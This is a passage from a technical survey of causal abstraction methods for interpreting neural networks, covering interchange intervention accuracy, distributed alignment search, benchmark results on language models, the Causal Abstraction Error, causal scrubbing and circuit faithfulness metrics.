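Errors accumulate when approximate abstractions are chained, although exact ones can be chained without loss. If error is measured with the Jensen–Shannon distance, the combined error of two steps is at most the sum of their errors. Zennaro and colleagues trace this result to Eigil Rischel. The bound holds because translating two distributions in the same way never increases the distance between them. Ten steps with an error of 0.05 each therefore have a combined error of at most 0.5, which is a weak guarantee even though each step's error is small.

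The sum is only an upper limit, because a later step can remove an earlier error. For example, rounding removes the error in the network whose unit stores a + b + 0.01c.

Rounding can also magnify errors. If the unit stores a + b + 0.1c, an output that is off by 0.6 becomes off by 1 after rounding. Beckers and colleagues account for this with a factor k, the most that the translation stretches the distance between the two models' results. If one detailed model is within α of another, and an algorithm describes the first exactly, then the algorithm describes the second to within kα. If instead the exact abstraction comes first and the approximation second, the error stays at α.

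They also ask whether every approximate abstraction can be split into an exact abstraction and an approximation. For constructive abstractions, the algorithm always exactly describes some modified version of the detailed model, with the same variables but different rules. When the detailed model is a neural network, there may be no set of weights that could produce the modified rules.

This can fail without separate groups of variables. In their counterexample, A, B and C are all normally 0, and the simple model records only whether A differs from B and whether B differs from C. It predicts that neither pair ever differs. Setting B to 1 makes both pairs differ, which gives an error of √2. Changing the rules to remove the error would require A to copy B whenever someone sets B, and B to copy A whenever someone sets A. This would create a causal loop, which their definitions forbid.

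### When the inputs change

An average error depends on how often each input occurs, so it can change even if the network and the algorithm stay the same. Networks A and B go wrong on 1 per cent of swaps when all digits are equally common, but on half of swaps if half of the source inputs begin with two nines. A worst-case error over all inputs doesn't change, as long as the new inputs were in the original set.

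Comparing distributions makes the problem worse, because errors that cancel on one set of inputs may not cancel on another. If the algorithm copies its input and the network outputs the opposite, the error is zero when 0 and 1 are equally common. But if 90 per cent of inputs are 1, the algorithm outputs 1 for 90 per cent of them and the network for only 10 per cent.

Felekis and colleagues call the distribution of these outside conditions the environment, and look for abstractions that work in a range of environments. They consider all environments within a chosen radius of the observed one, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Their method searches for the translation τ with the smallest error, averaged over interventions, in the worst of these environments. With a radius of zero, τ only has to work in the observed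 environment, and as the radius grows without limit, the requirement approaches working in every environment.

Their measure is one of several that mix averages and worst cases:

| Measure | What it compares | Over inputs | Over interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckers and colleagues, without probabilities | states | worst case | worst case |
| Beckers and colleagues, with probabilities | states | average | worst case |
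| Zennaro and colleagues | distributions | one fixed distribution | worst case |
| Peyrard and West | distributions | one fixed distribution | average |
| Felekis and colleagues | distributions | worst nearby distribution | average |

For linear translations, Felekis and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error inside the boundary. To calculate it, they add three quantities for each intervention: the mismatch in the observed environment, the shift allowed in the simple model, and the shift allowed in the detailed model multiplied by the most that τ can stretch it. They then square each sum and average the squares over interventions. A translation that stretches small differences is therefore riskier under a shift, even if it fits the observed data equally well.

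In tests on simulated linear models, a translation fitted only to the observed environment was slightly better than the robust one on clean data, but its error grew much faster as the researchers added noise. On fully corrupted images of coloured digits, the robust method cut the error from about 22,200 to 215. A radius about a third as large cut it to 48, so the radius derived from their theory was too cautious, although they chose the smaller one based on its results. On data from battery manufacturing, the method cut the error only from 320 to 297, with a spread of about 150 around each figure. None of these tests compared a trained network's activations with an algorithm, so it is still unknown how much the method would help there.

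## Interchange intervention accuracy and the search for an alignment

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree, depends on the alignment between them as well as on the two models. A low IIA may mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the experimenter looked for its variables in the wrong part of the network. Much of the work on IIA has therefore gone into finding better alignments.

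### Counting the swaps that agree

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* defines IIA for one high-level variable at a time:

IIA = (1/N²) × Σ 1[ H(b, s) = κ(L(b, s)) ], summed over all base inputs b and source inputs s

N is the number of possible inputs. H(b, s) is the algorithm's output on b when the variable takes its value from s, and L(b, s) is the network's output after the matching swap. The function κ turns the network's raw output into an answer, usually the option with the highest score. The square brackets equal 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Most networks have too many input pairs to test them all, so researchers estimate IIA from a random sample.

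The same paper gives an example small enough to check by hand. The algorithm computes "p and q". Its variable V1 copies p, V2 copies q, and the output is true if both are true. The network receives 1 for true and 0 for false, and has two hidden units:

- H1 = 0.45p + 0.05q
- H2 = 0.05p + 0.5q
- output = H1 + H2 − 1, where anything above zero means "true"

The network is right on all four inputs. It outputs 0.05 for (1, 1) and −0.45 or less for the others. The alignment pairs V1 with H1 and V2 with H2. Each variable has 4 × 4 = 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so there are 32 swaps. The network and the algorithm agree on 26 of them, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent.

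For V1, the algorithm predicts "true" after four of the 16 swaps:

| Base | Source of V1 | Algorithm | Network's output | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | true | 0.05 | true |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | true | 0 | false |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | true | 0 | false |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | true | −0.05 | false |

The other 12 swaps of V1 give "false" at both levels. V2 shows the same pattern, with three more failures. Four of the six failures give exactly zero, so the IIA would be 93.75 per cent if zero counted as "true".

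The 81.25 per cent is only slightly better than the 75 per cent a network would score by always answering "false", which is what the algorithm predicts for 24 of the 32 swaps. The network correctly answers "true" after only two swaps, and both use (1, 1) as base and source, so they change nothing. It gets every swap wrong that should produce "true" from two different inputs.

### How to read a score

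A score should be compared with what a meaningless alignment would get. In the hierarchical equality task, where "true" and "false" are equally common, that is about 50 per cent. For language models, researchers have to measure this baseline. Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured it in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* by swapping randomly chosen directions in a layer's activations. They used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a standard set of tasks and models for comparing methods, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. The random swaps scored between 7 and 33 per cent on average, depending on the task, the variable and the model.

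One of the benchmark's tasks shows where the 33 per cent comes from. A prompt states that coconuts are brown, asks what colour they are, and lists four colours labelled X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the answer is C. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right option, then outputs the label at that position. Suppose the right option in the source prompt is fourth and the labels are K, B, Q and D. Swapping the position should change the answer to A, the fourth label in the base prompt. Swapping the label should change it to D. The benchmark also includes sources that differ from the base only in their labels, and for these, swapping the position should not change the answer. These cases make up a third of the score, and a swap that has no effect passes all of them.

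This makes scores hard to interpret. The best method in the original benchmark averages 78 per cent over layers for the position variable in Qwen-2.5, a small language model. If all the swaps that should change nothing came out right, only 67 per cent of the others did. The average also mixes layers that hold the position with layers that don't. Llama-3.1, a larger model, has nearly the same average, 77 per cent, but its best layer reaches only 91 per cent, while Qwen's best layer matches the algorithm on every tested swap.

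It helps to score the swaps that should change the output separately from those that shouldn't, as *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) does for one of its tasks. For the network that computes "p and q", the scores are 50 per cent on the eight swaps that should change the output and 92 per cent on the other 24.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat inputs that the network gets wrong. MIB drops every pair in which the model answers the base or the source incorrectly. An algorithm that is always right can't match a wrong answer even without a swap, so the filter keeps ordinary mistakes from counting against the alignment. But it leaves much of the network's behaviour untested. Gemma-2, a Google model with two billion parameters, gets about 80 per cent of the benchmark's easy science questions right. If its errors on the two questions in a pair are independent, the filter discards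 more than a third of all pairs.

Muratore and Mathis tested two alignments on those questions without the filter. They trained the first to make swaps produce the correct answer, and the second to make swaps reproduce the model's own probabilities for the four options. In 111 of their 589 test pairs, Gemma-2 had answered the source question wrongly. On those pairs, swaps reproduced the model's wrong answer 72.1 per cent of the time with the first alignment and 85.9 per cent with the second. The second is therefore better for explaining why the model goes wrong, but it scores lower on the benchmark, at 70.0 per cent against 71.5, because the benchmark compares the output with the correct answer and leaves out the model's mistakes.

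IIA checks only the top answer, so it misses differences in confidence. In the same experiment, Gemma-2 gave its chosen option an average probability of just 0.78 on questions it got right. The alignment trained on the full set of probabilities reproduced them with an average divergence of 0.020, where zero is a perfect match, compared with 0.117 for an alignment trained only on the model's top answer. A user who cares about the model's confidence needs this kind of comparison as well as IIA.

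A score may not carry over to prompts in another format, either. Muratore and Mathis trained alignments for the position variable on capital-letter labels, then tested them on other labels. With lowercase letters, every swap worked. When the base prompt had digits as labels, only 45 to 49 per cent of swaps worked, although the model answered 95 per cent of those questions correctly.

### Variables spread across neurons

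Early experiments paired each high-level variable with its own group of neurons, but the next layer of a network can work with a mixture just as well. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with another network that computes "p and q":

- H1 = cos 20° × p − sin 20° × q, or about 0.94p − 0.34q
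- H2 = sin 20° × p + cos 20° × q, or about 0.34p + 0.94q
- output = H1 + H2 − 1.8

The hidden layer now rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees around the origin. The network is again right on all four inputs, but some interchange interventions fail. When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), the algorithm outputs "true" if p is copied from the source. Copying H1 in the network instead gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". Copying H2 from (0, 1) into (1, 1) also fails. The other 30 interventions succeed, so the IIA is 93.75 per cent.

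Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates, Y1 and Y2, which equal p and q exactly. If the experimenter swaps Y1 instead of H1 and then undoes the rotation, the hidden units hold 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, which means "true". All 32 swaps now succeed. The network and the algorithm have not changed, so the choice of coordinates caused the two failures.

### Learning the rotation

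In a real network, nobody knows the right angle, and a layer can have thousands of dimensions instead of two. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation from examples:

1. Choose a layer, a high-level variable and a number k of coordinates for it. Start with a random rotation.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate the layer's activations from both runs.
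3. Replace k of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its calculation.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction for the same swap.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the predicted answer becomes more likely, then repeat with other pairs.

The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed throughout. If h_b and h_s are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the swap produces

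h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the k learned directions. Everything at right angles to those directions keeps its base value. A rotation can be undone exactly and preserves all distances, so it adds and loses no information. The method would also work with non-linear alignment maps, which allow much more freedom.

The researcher has to choose the layer and k, usually by trying several. Boundless DAS, which Wu and others introduced in 2023 in a study of the language model Alpaca, learns k along with the rotation.

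Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network trained on hierarchical equality. The algorithm with one variable for each pair of shapes reached an IIA of 100 per cent in the first hidden layer. The best alignment from a search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent, and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 73 per cent. The score dropped to between 51 and 67 per cent in the second layer and to about 50 per cent in the third, so the values of the two variables are available separately only early in the network. A different algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first shape, scored about 50 per cent in every layer, even though it solves the task equally well. All these scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the input pairs used to learn the rotation and each is the best of three runs.

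A fine-tuned BERT also reached 100 per cent IIA on the sentence task with "dance" and "move", where the high-level variable was whether one word implies the other. But when the researchers searched within the learned directions, they found a smaller set that stored just the identity of the first word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. BERT was storing the two words, and the relation between them could be computed later. In the hierarchical equality network, the same search for the first shape reached only about 51 per cent, so that network passed the check. A perfect IIA for a variable therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has computed it by that point in the network.

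As a control, they applied DAS to untrained networks that performed the equality task at chance. DAS raised the IIA above 50 per cent only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large random layer contains many accidental patterns that a rotation can isolate.

### Scores on language models in 2025 and 2026

MIB compares DAS with simpler ways of choosing what to swap. One replaces a layer's entire activation vector at a given word. Another learns which neurons to swap. A third learns which features from a sparse autoencoder to swap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The table gives the IIA for the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The random scores come from Muratore and Mathis, and the others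 from *MIB* and from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

| Task and variable | Random directions | Whole vector | Neurons | Autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: position | 33 (33) | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Colour questions: label | 16 (31) | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Science questions: position | 33 (33) | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
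| Science questions: label | 17 (28) | 68 (100) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 88 (99) |
| Two-digit addition: carried one | 26 (26) | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |
| Facts about cities: continent | – | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| Facts about cities: country | – | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| Facts about cities: language | – | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |

DAS has the highest average in every row. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since DAS is the only one of these methods that uses the algorithm's predictions to construct its directions. The others use the predictions only to select from existing directions. Individual neurons come second in every row, ahead of the autoencoder features, which take far more compute to produce.

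Replacing the whole vector scores 100 per cent for the label at the best layer. This is a weak result, because near the end of the network the vector already contains the answer, so copying all of it copies the source's answer. The position variable is a harder test because the source's position has to combine with the base's labels, so copying the whole vector fails.

For facts about cities, the swap has to be selective. If the base is about Paris and the source is about Tokyo, swapping the continent should change the answer to a question about the continent but leave the answer about language as French. Even the best layer falls well short of 100 per cent for all three attributes. For the carried one in addition problems, the published averages for DAS on Gemma-2 conflict. The conference version of the paper gives 56 per cent and a later version gives 31 per cent. The later figure is the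 one that Muratore and Mathis could reproduce.

In MIB's remaining task, GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The score is the squared error in how much higher the model rates "Mary" than "John". DAS had errors of 2.20 and 2.08 for the algorithm's two variables, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole components. The improvement is small, and an error of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how large that difference usually is.

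In late 2025, Arad and colleagues reported the results of an open competition on the benchmark. Only one team entered the part on causal variables, with two variants of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. On facts about cities in Llama-3.1, the variants raised the average scores from 75 to about 84 per cent for continent, from 58 to about 70 for country, and from 63 to about 72 for language. They barely improved the score for the label in the colour questions, and the one variant tested on addition did no better than DAS. The organisers called for more checks that such methods find variables the model uses.

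A year later, Muratore and Mathis's method did about as well as DAS when both had the same data and training time, and it needs less preparation. The researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should affect them, and the method takes the target probabilities from the model itself. For the position variable in Gemma-2, it reached 90.8 per cent at one layer, compared with 91.4 per cent for training on the benchmark's prepared pairs and correct answers. It did worse than DAS on facts about cities, where the model's probabilities are less concentrated.

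Small differences between these scores mean little. The colour task has only 50 public test questions, so at the layer Muratore and Mathis examined, one pair changed the score by 0.8 points. Most entries also come from a single training run. The larger gaps, such as those between DAS and random directions or between the label and the position, are more reliable. They show that models with up to eight billion parameters store some variables of a simple algorithm in a form that experimenters can move from one prompt to another, though this works far better for some variables than for others.

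### Finding the right place more cheaply

DAS learns a separate rotation for each layer and each value of k, and most of these are useless. PLOT, which Chang and colleagues published in May 2026, narrows down the candidates first. It swaps each part of the network on many pairs of inputs and records how the output changes, then does the same for each variable in the algorithm. A part is a good candidate for storing a variable if swapping either one changes the outputs in much the same way.

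The matching uses optimal transport, which moves weight from one set of points to another with the smallest total penalty. Here each variable distributes weight over the parts of the network, and the penalty is larger the more the effects of the variable and the part differ. PLOT then uses a separate set of pairs to decide how many parts to swap and how strongly, and a final set to measure the IIA. It can also choose a layer first and then the directions within it. The result can serve as an alignment by itself or be used to choose which layer DAS searches.

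| Task and network | DAS everywhere | DAS where PLOT points | PLOT alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, 48 hidden units | 99.7%, 184 seconds | – | 99.3%, 4 seconds |
| Adding two 4-bit numbers, 16-unit recurrent network | 99.1%, 55 seconds | 99.1%, 15 seconds | 93.6%, 20 seconds |
| Colour questions, Gemma-2 | 89.6%, 510 minutes | 87.5%, 25 minutes | 86.1%, 68 minutes |

The figures are averages over ten runs for the equality task and five for the others. In the last two rows, the figures for PLOT alone come from its two-stage version, which uses principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. On Gemma-2, using PLOT to guide DAS cut the running time by a factor of 20 and lowered the IIA by two points, about as much as the score varied between runs. PLOT alone is harder to recommend on Gemma-2, because a method that learns which principal components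 to swap reached an IIA of 85.7 per cent in 15 minutes, less than a quarter of the time PLOT alone took.

The result on hierarchical equality also weakens one argument for rotations. Geiger and colleagues got an IIA of at most 73 per cent from individual neurons, while PLOT got 99.3 per cent from neurons without rotation. The two groups trained different networks, but their search methods probably matter too. Geiger and colleagues' brute-force search tried only blocks of neighbouring neurons, although the order of neurons in such a network is arbitrary. PLOT can combine any neurons and adjust the strength of the swap. A low IIA for neurons may therefore reflect a poor search over neurons.

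### Training a network to match the algorithm

Interchange intervention training starts with a chosen alignment instead of searching for one. The researcher decides which part of the network should hold each variable, then trains the network's weights until swaps there have the effects that the algorithm predicts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* introduced the method, and DAS later used the same training objective to learn the rotation instead of the weights. Each training step runs the network on a base and a source, swaps the chosen activations, and updates the weights involved in both runs. If the error on all swaps falls to zero, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network for those swaps. For the network that computes "p and q", a single update raised the IIA from 81.25 to 100 per cent and changed no hidden-layer weight by more than about 0.05.

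The largest gain was on a task with four handwritten digits in a square. The top left digit determined which of the other three was the right answer. During training, certain digits never appeared in certain corners, and the test used the missing combinations.

| Training | Accuracy on new combinations | IIA on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, plus images with swapped corners | 90.9% | 92.0% |
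| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between corners | 0.1% | 16.9% |

All four networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on the training images. The ordinary network also had an IIA of 88.8 per cent on those images, even though it failed completely on new combinations. Most of the improvement seems to come from training the network to treat a digit the same way in every corner. Swapping corners in the images also does this, and gets within three points of the full method. Without swaps between corners, interchange intervention training barely helped.

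The benefits were uneven on a task in which a network follows written instructions to move around a grid. Accuracy on objects with a new combination of size and shape rose from 42 to 66 per cent, but on routes in a new direction it rose only from 0 to 0.3 per cent. Also training the network to make the variables easy to read out raised accuracy on these routes to only 15 per cent.

BERT had previously reached about 90 per cent accuracy on a harder version of the sentence task. Interchange intervention training, which swaps activations during training, brought both its accuracy and its IIA close to 100 per cent. Training on extra sentence pairs built from the same algorithm also gave perfect accuracy, but IIA stayed very low.

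The method reduced accuracy only slightly, but it needs a correct algorithm before training starts, which restricts it to tasks that people already know how to solve step by step. The results also depend on the location chosen. In BERT, the early layers gave worse results than layer 6 and above, and in the digit network, layers close to the output didn't work. Training also replaces the network that someone may have wanted to understand, so a high IIA afterwards is evidence only about the new network. The ordinary digit network, with the same architecture, still scores 20.6 per cent on new combinations.

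## Testing intermediate variables and the parts an explanation ignores

IIA measures how often the algorithm predicts the network's output after a swap. Someone who says that an algorithm describes a network usually means more than that:

- After an intervention, the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.
- The algorithm's intermediate variables also have the right values.
- The unmapped variables have no influence on the result.

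A test that compares only outputs can give a perfect score to a variable matched with the wrong unit. For example, a researcher studying the network that adds three digits by first computing S = a + b might add a variable P to the algorithm. P records whether the first digit is odd, and no later step uses it. The researcher then pairs P with a unit that stores the third digit and that later layers ignore. Swapping P never changes the algorithm's output, and swapping the unit never changes the network's. The IIA for P is therefore 100 per cent, even though the unit does not record whether the first digit is odd.

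IIA misses the influence of an unmapped unit if that influence doesn't show on the tested inputs. Suppose the network has an unmapped unit that would add 100 to the output if it were on, but it is off for every input in the test and swapping S never turns it on. The IIA for S is then 100 per cent too. IIA does detect some unmapped influences. If an unmapped unit held a second copy of a + b, and a later layer averaged the two copies, then copying S from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) would give an average of 6 and an output of 6 + 3 = 9 instead of 12.

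Constructive abstraction does require the intermediate variables to match. But it allows no interventions on unmapped variables, so it also assumes, without testing, that those variables are irrelevant.

### The Causal Abstraction Error

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, propose a measure that tests all three claims. They call it the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). In the notation used above for the worst-case distance, it is

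CAE = average over i and u of D( τ(L(u, i)), H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) )

Here i is an intervention on the network and u is an input. D measures how far apart the two results are, for example by their squared difference. It can compare values of any variable in the algorithm, including intermediate ones. For the variable P, it would compare the "odd" or "even" read from the unit with the true answer, and the two would differ about half the time.

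The experimenter can sample interventions in two ways. Top-down sampling sets a random number of the algorithm's variables to random values, then picks a random network intervention that translates to those values. Bottom-up sampling sets random network variables and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. If the error is zero under one method, it is zero under the other, but otherwise the two errors can differ a lot. In the petition example, suppose the simple model is wrong only when at least 30 of the 33 people in a group vote yes. Top-down sampling picks each count equally often, so it sets the group to such a count in 4 of 34 draws. Bottom-up sampling that flips a coin for each voter produces such a count less than once in a million draws.

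To test the unmapped variables, the experimenter also overwrites them with noise in some of the runs. Continuous variables get Gaussian noise, whole numbers change by −1, 0 or 1, and true-or-false variables get a random value. The experimenter makes no matching change to the algorithm, because if it is a correct explanation, these variables shouldn't matter. If the noise changes any of the network's translated values, the change adds to the error.

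The CAE requires more information than IIA. The researcher has to specify how the network represents every value of each high-level variable, and be able to set the network to any of those values. IIA requires only the location of each variable in the network, because running the network on the source input supplies the value.

### Ten systems with known explanations

Testing whether a measure distinguishes good explanations from bad ones requires systems whose correct explanation is already known. Méloux and colleagues built a benchmark of ten such systems and made broken versions of each by changing the explanation, the alignment or the system itself.

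| System | Detailed model | Explanation | One of the broken versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | ideal gas law | gas too dense for the law |
| Predators and prey | individual animals | two equations for population sizes | prey breed 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 drifting particles | heat equation | heat never spreads in the equation |
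| Heat in two dimensions | vibrating 16 × 16 lattice | heat equation | heat spreads ten times too fast |
| Magnet | atoms with spins | spins on a rigid grid | spins interact twice as strongly |
| Small transformer | network compiled from a program | rank each number in a list | ranks reversed |
| Fly embryo genes | genes in six cells | one gene activates another next door | alignment points to the wrong cells |
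| Logic circuit | individual wires | two-bit addition | internal carry inverted, then corrected |
| Transistor circuit | voltages | true-or-false gates | "or" in place of "exclusive or" |
| MOS 6502 processor | transistors or gates | gates or instructions | one bit of a register stuck at zero |

Méloux and colleagues ran more than thirty measures on these systems. Some compare only ordinary outputs, some compare how outputs respond to changes in the inputs, some look for the explanation's variables in the system's internal states, as a probe does, and the rest use interventions. On a scale from 0 to 1, a good measure had to give a correct explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15. Causal abstraction measures were the best at separating correct explanations from broken ones, and they worked on every system. Many of the others could not produce a score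 for some systems, or gave correct explanations a high error. These included the Sobol indices, which measure how much each input contributes to the variation in the output. Méloux and colleagues note that they ran the Sobol indices with too few samples, so the results may understate how well that measure works.

The CAE also gave sensible intermediate values. In a thin gas, the ideal gas law had an error between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on whether pressure, volume or temperature was predicted. The error rose to nearly 1 as the gas became denser. When the researchers replaced temperature in the law with its square root, the error was about 0.7. The Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the particles' size and attraction, stayed accurate up to higher densities. Méloux and colleagues describe it as slightly better than the ideal gas law in most conditions in the thin gas, but in their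 results its error was lower for only one of the three predictions. Each figure comes from ten samples, so the differences are probably not meaningful.

Only one of the benchmark's ten systems is a neural network, a transformer that ranks three numbers using weights written by a compiler. The benchmark includes no trained networks, for which the correct explanation would be unknown and the alignment would have to be learned.

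### Six failures that ordinary outputs hide

Méloux and colleagues also designed six small failures to be as hard to notice as possible. In each, the broken explanation predicts the same outputs as the correct one on ordinary inputs. They said a measure caught a failure if its scores for the broken and correct explanations differed significantly over 100 runs.

| Failure | What is wrong | IIA | CAE without noise in unmapped variables | Full CAE |
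|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause | an unmapped food supply multiplies the number of prey | missed | missed | caught |
| XOR leak | two unmapped variables can switch the output on | missed | missed | caught |
| Wrong intermediate value | the algorithm's middle variable is 1.5 times too large, and a later step corrects it | missed | caught | caught |
| False link | the algorithm says the middle variable causes the output, but it doesn't | caught | caught | caught |
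| Unreachable value | the algorithm is wrong about a value that no ordinary input produces | caught | caught | caught |
| Missing link | the algorithm says the middle variable doesn't cause the output, but it does | missed | caught | caught |

In the XOR leak, the algorithm copies its input X to a middle variable M and then copies M to the output. The detailed system does the same, except that its output is "m or (a xor b)", where a and b are unmapped and "a xor b" is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Both are normally 0, so the output normally equals m.

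| a | b | Output when m = 0 | Output when m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm predicts that the output equals m, which is right in the top two rows. Interventions on X and M never change a or b, so a measure limited to those variables can't detect the leak, however many interventions it samples. If the experimenter sets a and b to independent random values, exactly one of them is 1 half the time. The output is then 1 regardless of m, so the prediction is wrong when m = 0. If m is 0 and 1 equally often, the prediction is wrong in a quarter of these runs.

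The overall error therefore depends on how often the experimenter disturbs the unmapped variables. Disturbing them in every run gives an error rate of 25 per cent. Disturbing them in one run in ten gives 2.5 per cent, and the explanation would then count as correct under the benchmark's thresholds. Two CAE figures are comparable only if the unmapped variables were disturbed in the same share of runs.

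The wrong intermediate value is a less clear failure. The detailed system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the algorithm computes m = 3x and then ⅔m + 3. On an input of 5, m is 10 in the system and 15 in the algorithm, but both output 13. Copying m from this run into a run on any other input also gives 13 in both. The CAE detects the difference because it compares the two values of m directly, but if the alignment said that the algorithm's m is 1.5 times the system's, the match would be exact. IIA doesn't specify how m is encoded, so it is enough for a claim that a certain part of a network carries a variable, but not for a claim about which value that part holds.

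Surprisingly, the benchmark found that IIA fails to detect the missing link but catches the unreachable value. IIA as usually defined should do the opposite. In the missing link, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then 1.5m + 0.5, while the algorithm computes its output, 3x + 2, straight from x. Copying m from a run on 3 into a run on 1 changes the system's output from 5 to 11, but the algorithm still gives 5, so IIA should detect the mismatch. It should miss the unreachable value because swaps between ordinary inputs never produce that value. The discrepancy is probably due to how the benchmark implements IIA or samples the source runs. A different implementation might therefore catch a different pair of failures, but it would still miss the three at the top of the table.

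The full CAE detected every failure, but the same people designed both it and the failures. The benchmark's ten main systems add little evidence that disturbing unmapped variables is useful, since at most two of them have any. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the logic circuit does.) The two failures at the top of the table prove that an unmapped variable can invalidate an explanation without affecting IIA, but they don't show how often this happens in trained networks.

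### Causal scrubbing

An earlier method, causal scrubbing, tested the ignored parts with real activations instead of noise. Lawrence Chan and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It is based on the idea that an explanation implies which activations one could replace without changing what the network does.

For the adding network, the explanation says that one unit depends only on a + b, another only on c, and that nothing else matters. On the input (1, 2, 3), the experimenter could then make these replacements together:

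- The unit for a + b gets its activation from another input where a + b = 3, such as (0, 3, 8).
- The unit for c gets its activation from an input where c = 3, such as (7, 7, 3).
- Everything else gets its activations from a random input, such as (9, 4, 1).

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often changing a variable produces the predicted new output. Causal scrubbing instead changes the network's activations in ways that keep every variable in the explanation the same, so the output should not change if the explanation is right. The causal scrubbing score is the share of its original performance that the network keeps.

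Causal scrubbing can also miss errors in an explanation. An explanation in which every detail of the input matters permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. If no other input shares the property that a component supposedly depends on, there is nothing to replace the component's activation with. Causal scrubbing would also miss the XOR leak, because a and b are 0 on every ordinary input, and replacing 0 with 0 has no effect.

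Redwood Research's first scores were low: an author later recalled around 20 and 50 per cent for explanations of how one small model continues repeated sequences and how another checks whether brackets balance. The author had expected to know how to interpret such scores, but wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 50 per cent could mean that an explanation is mostly right but misses some minor factors, or that it is basically wrong. Redwood soon gave up interpretability work, partly because of these results. The author now thinks researchers should judge such techniques by whether they help with a practical task. The author also thinks the method has had little follow-up, though another commenter pointed to several uses.

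### Replacing everything outside a circuit

Research on circuits relies on a simpler test. A circuit is a small part of a network, made up of components and the connections between them, that supposedly produces a particular behaviour. To test one, researchers leave the circuit alone and ablate the rest, meaning that they replace its activations with something uninformative. In this field, "faithfulness" has the narrow meaning of how well the circuit then reproduces the full network's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as

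faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m is a measure of performance, and "nothing" is the network with every component ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. The test concerns only the claim that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant, since a circuit need not say what any of its parts represent.

Even for that claim, a score of 1 is not enough. The earlier network has two units that are always on, and either is enough for an output of 1. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, even though the other could produce the output alone. Researchers therefore also ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the network. If the behaviour remains, as it does here, the circuit is incomplete. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also compares circuits with chance, and each of 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random sets of connections of the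 same size.

A bigger problem is that the score depends on how researchers ablate. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". The score is how much of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" the circuit keeps. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87 per cent. They ablated whole components, used average activations as replacements, and treated each word position separately. Other reasonable choices gave very different results:

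- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. With separate word positions, which best fits the discoverers' own description of the circuit, the median was well over 100 per cent.
- Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it.
- Ablating at every word position also lowered it, and some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

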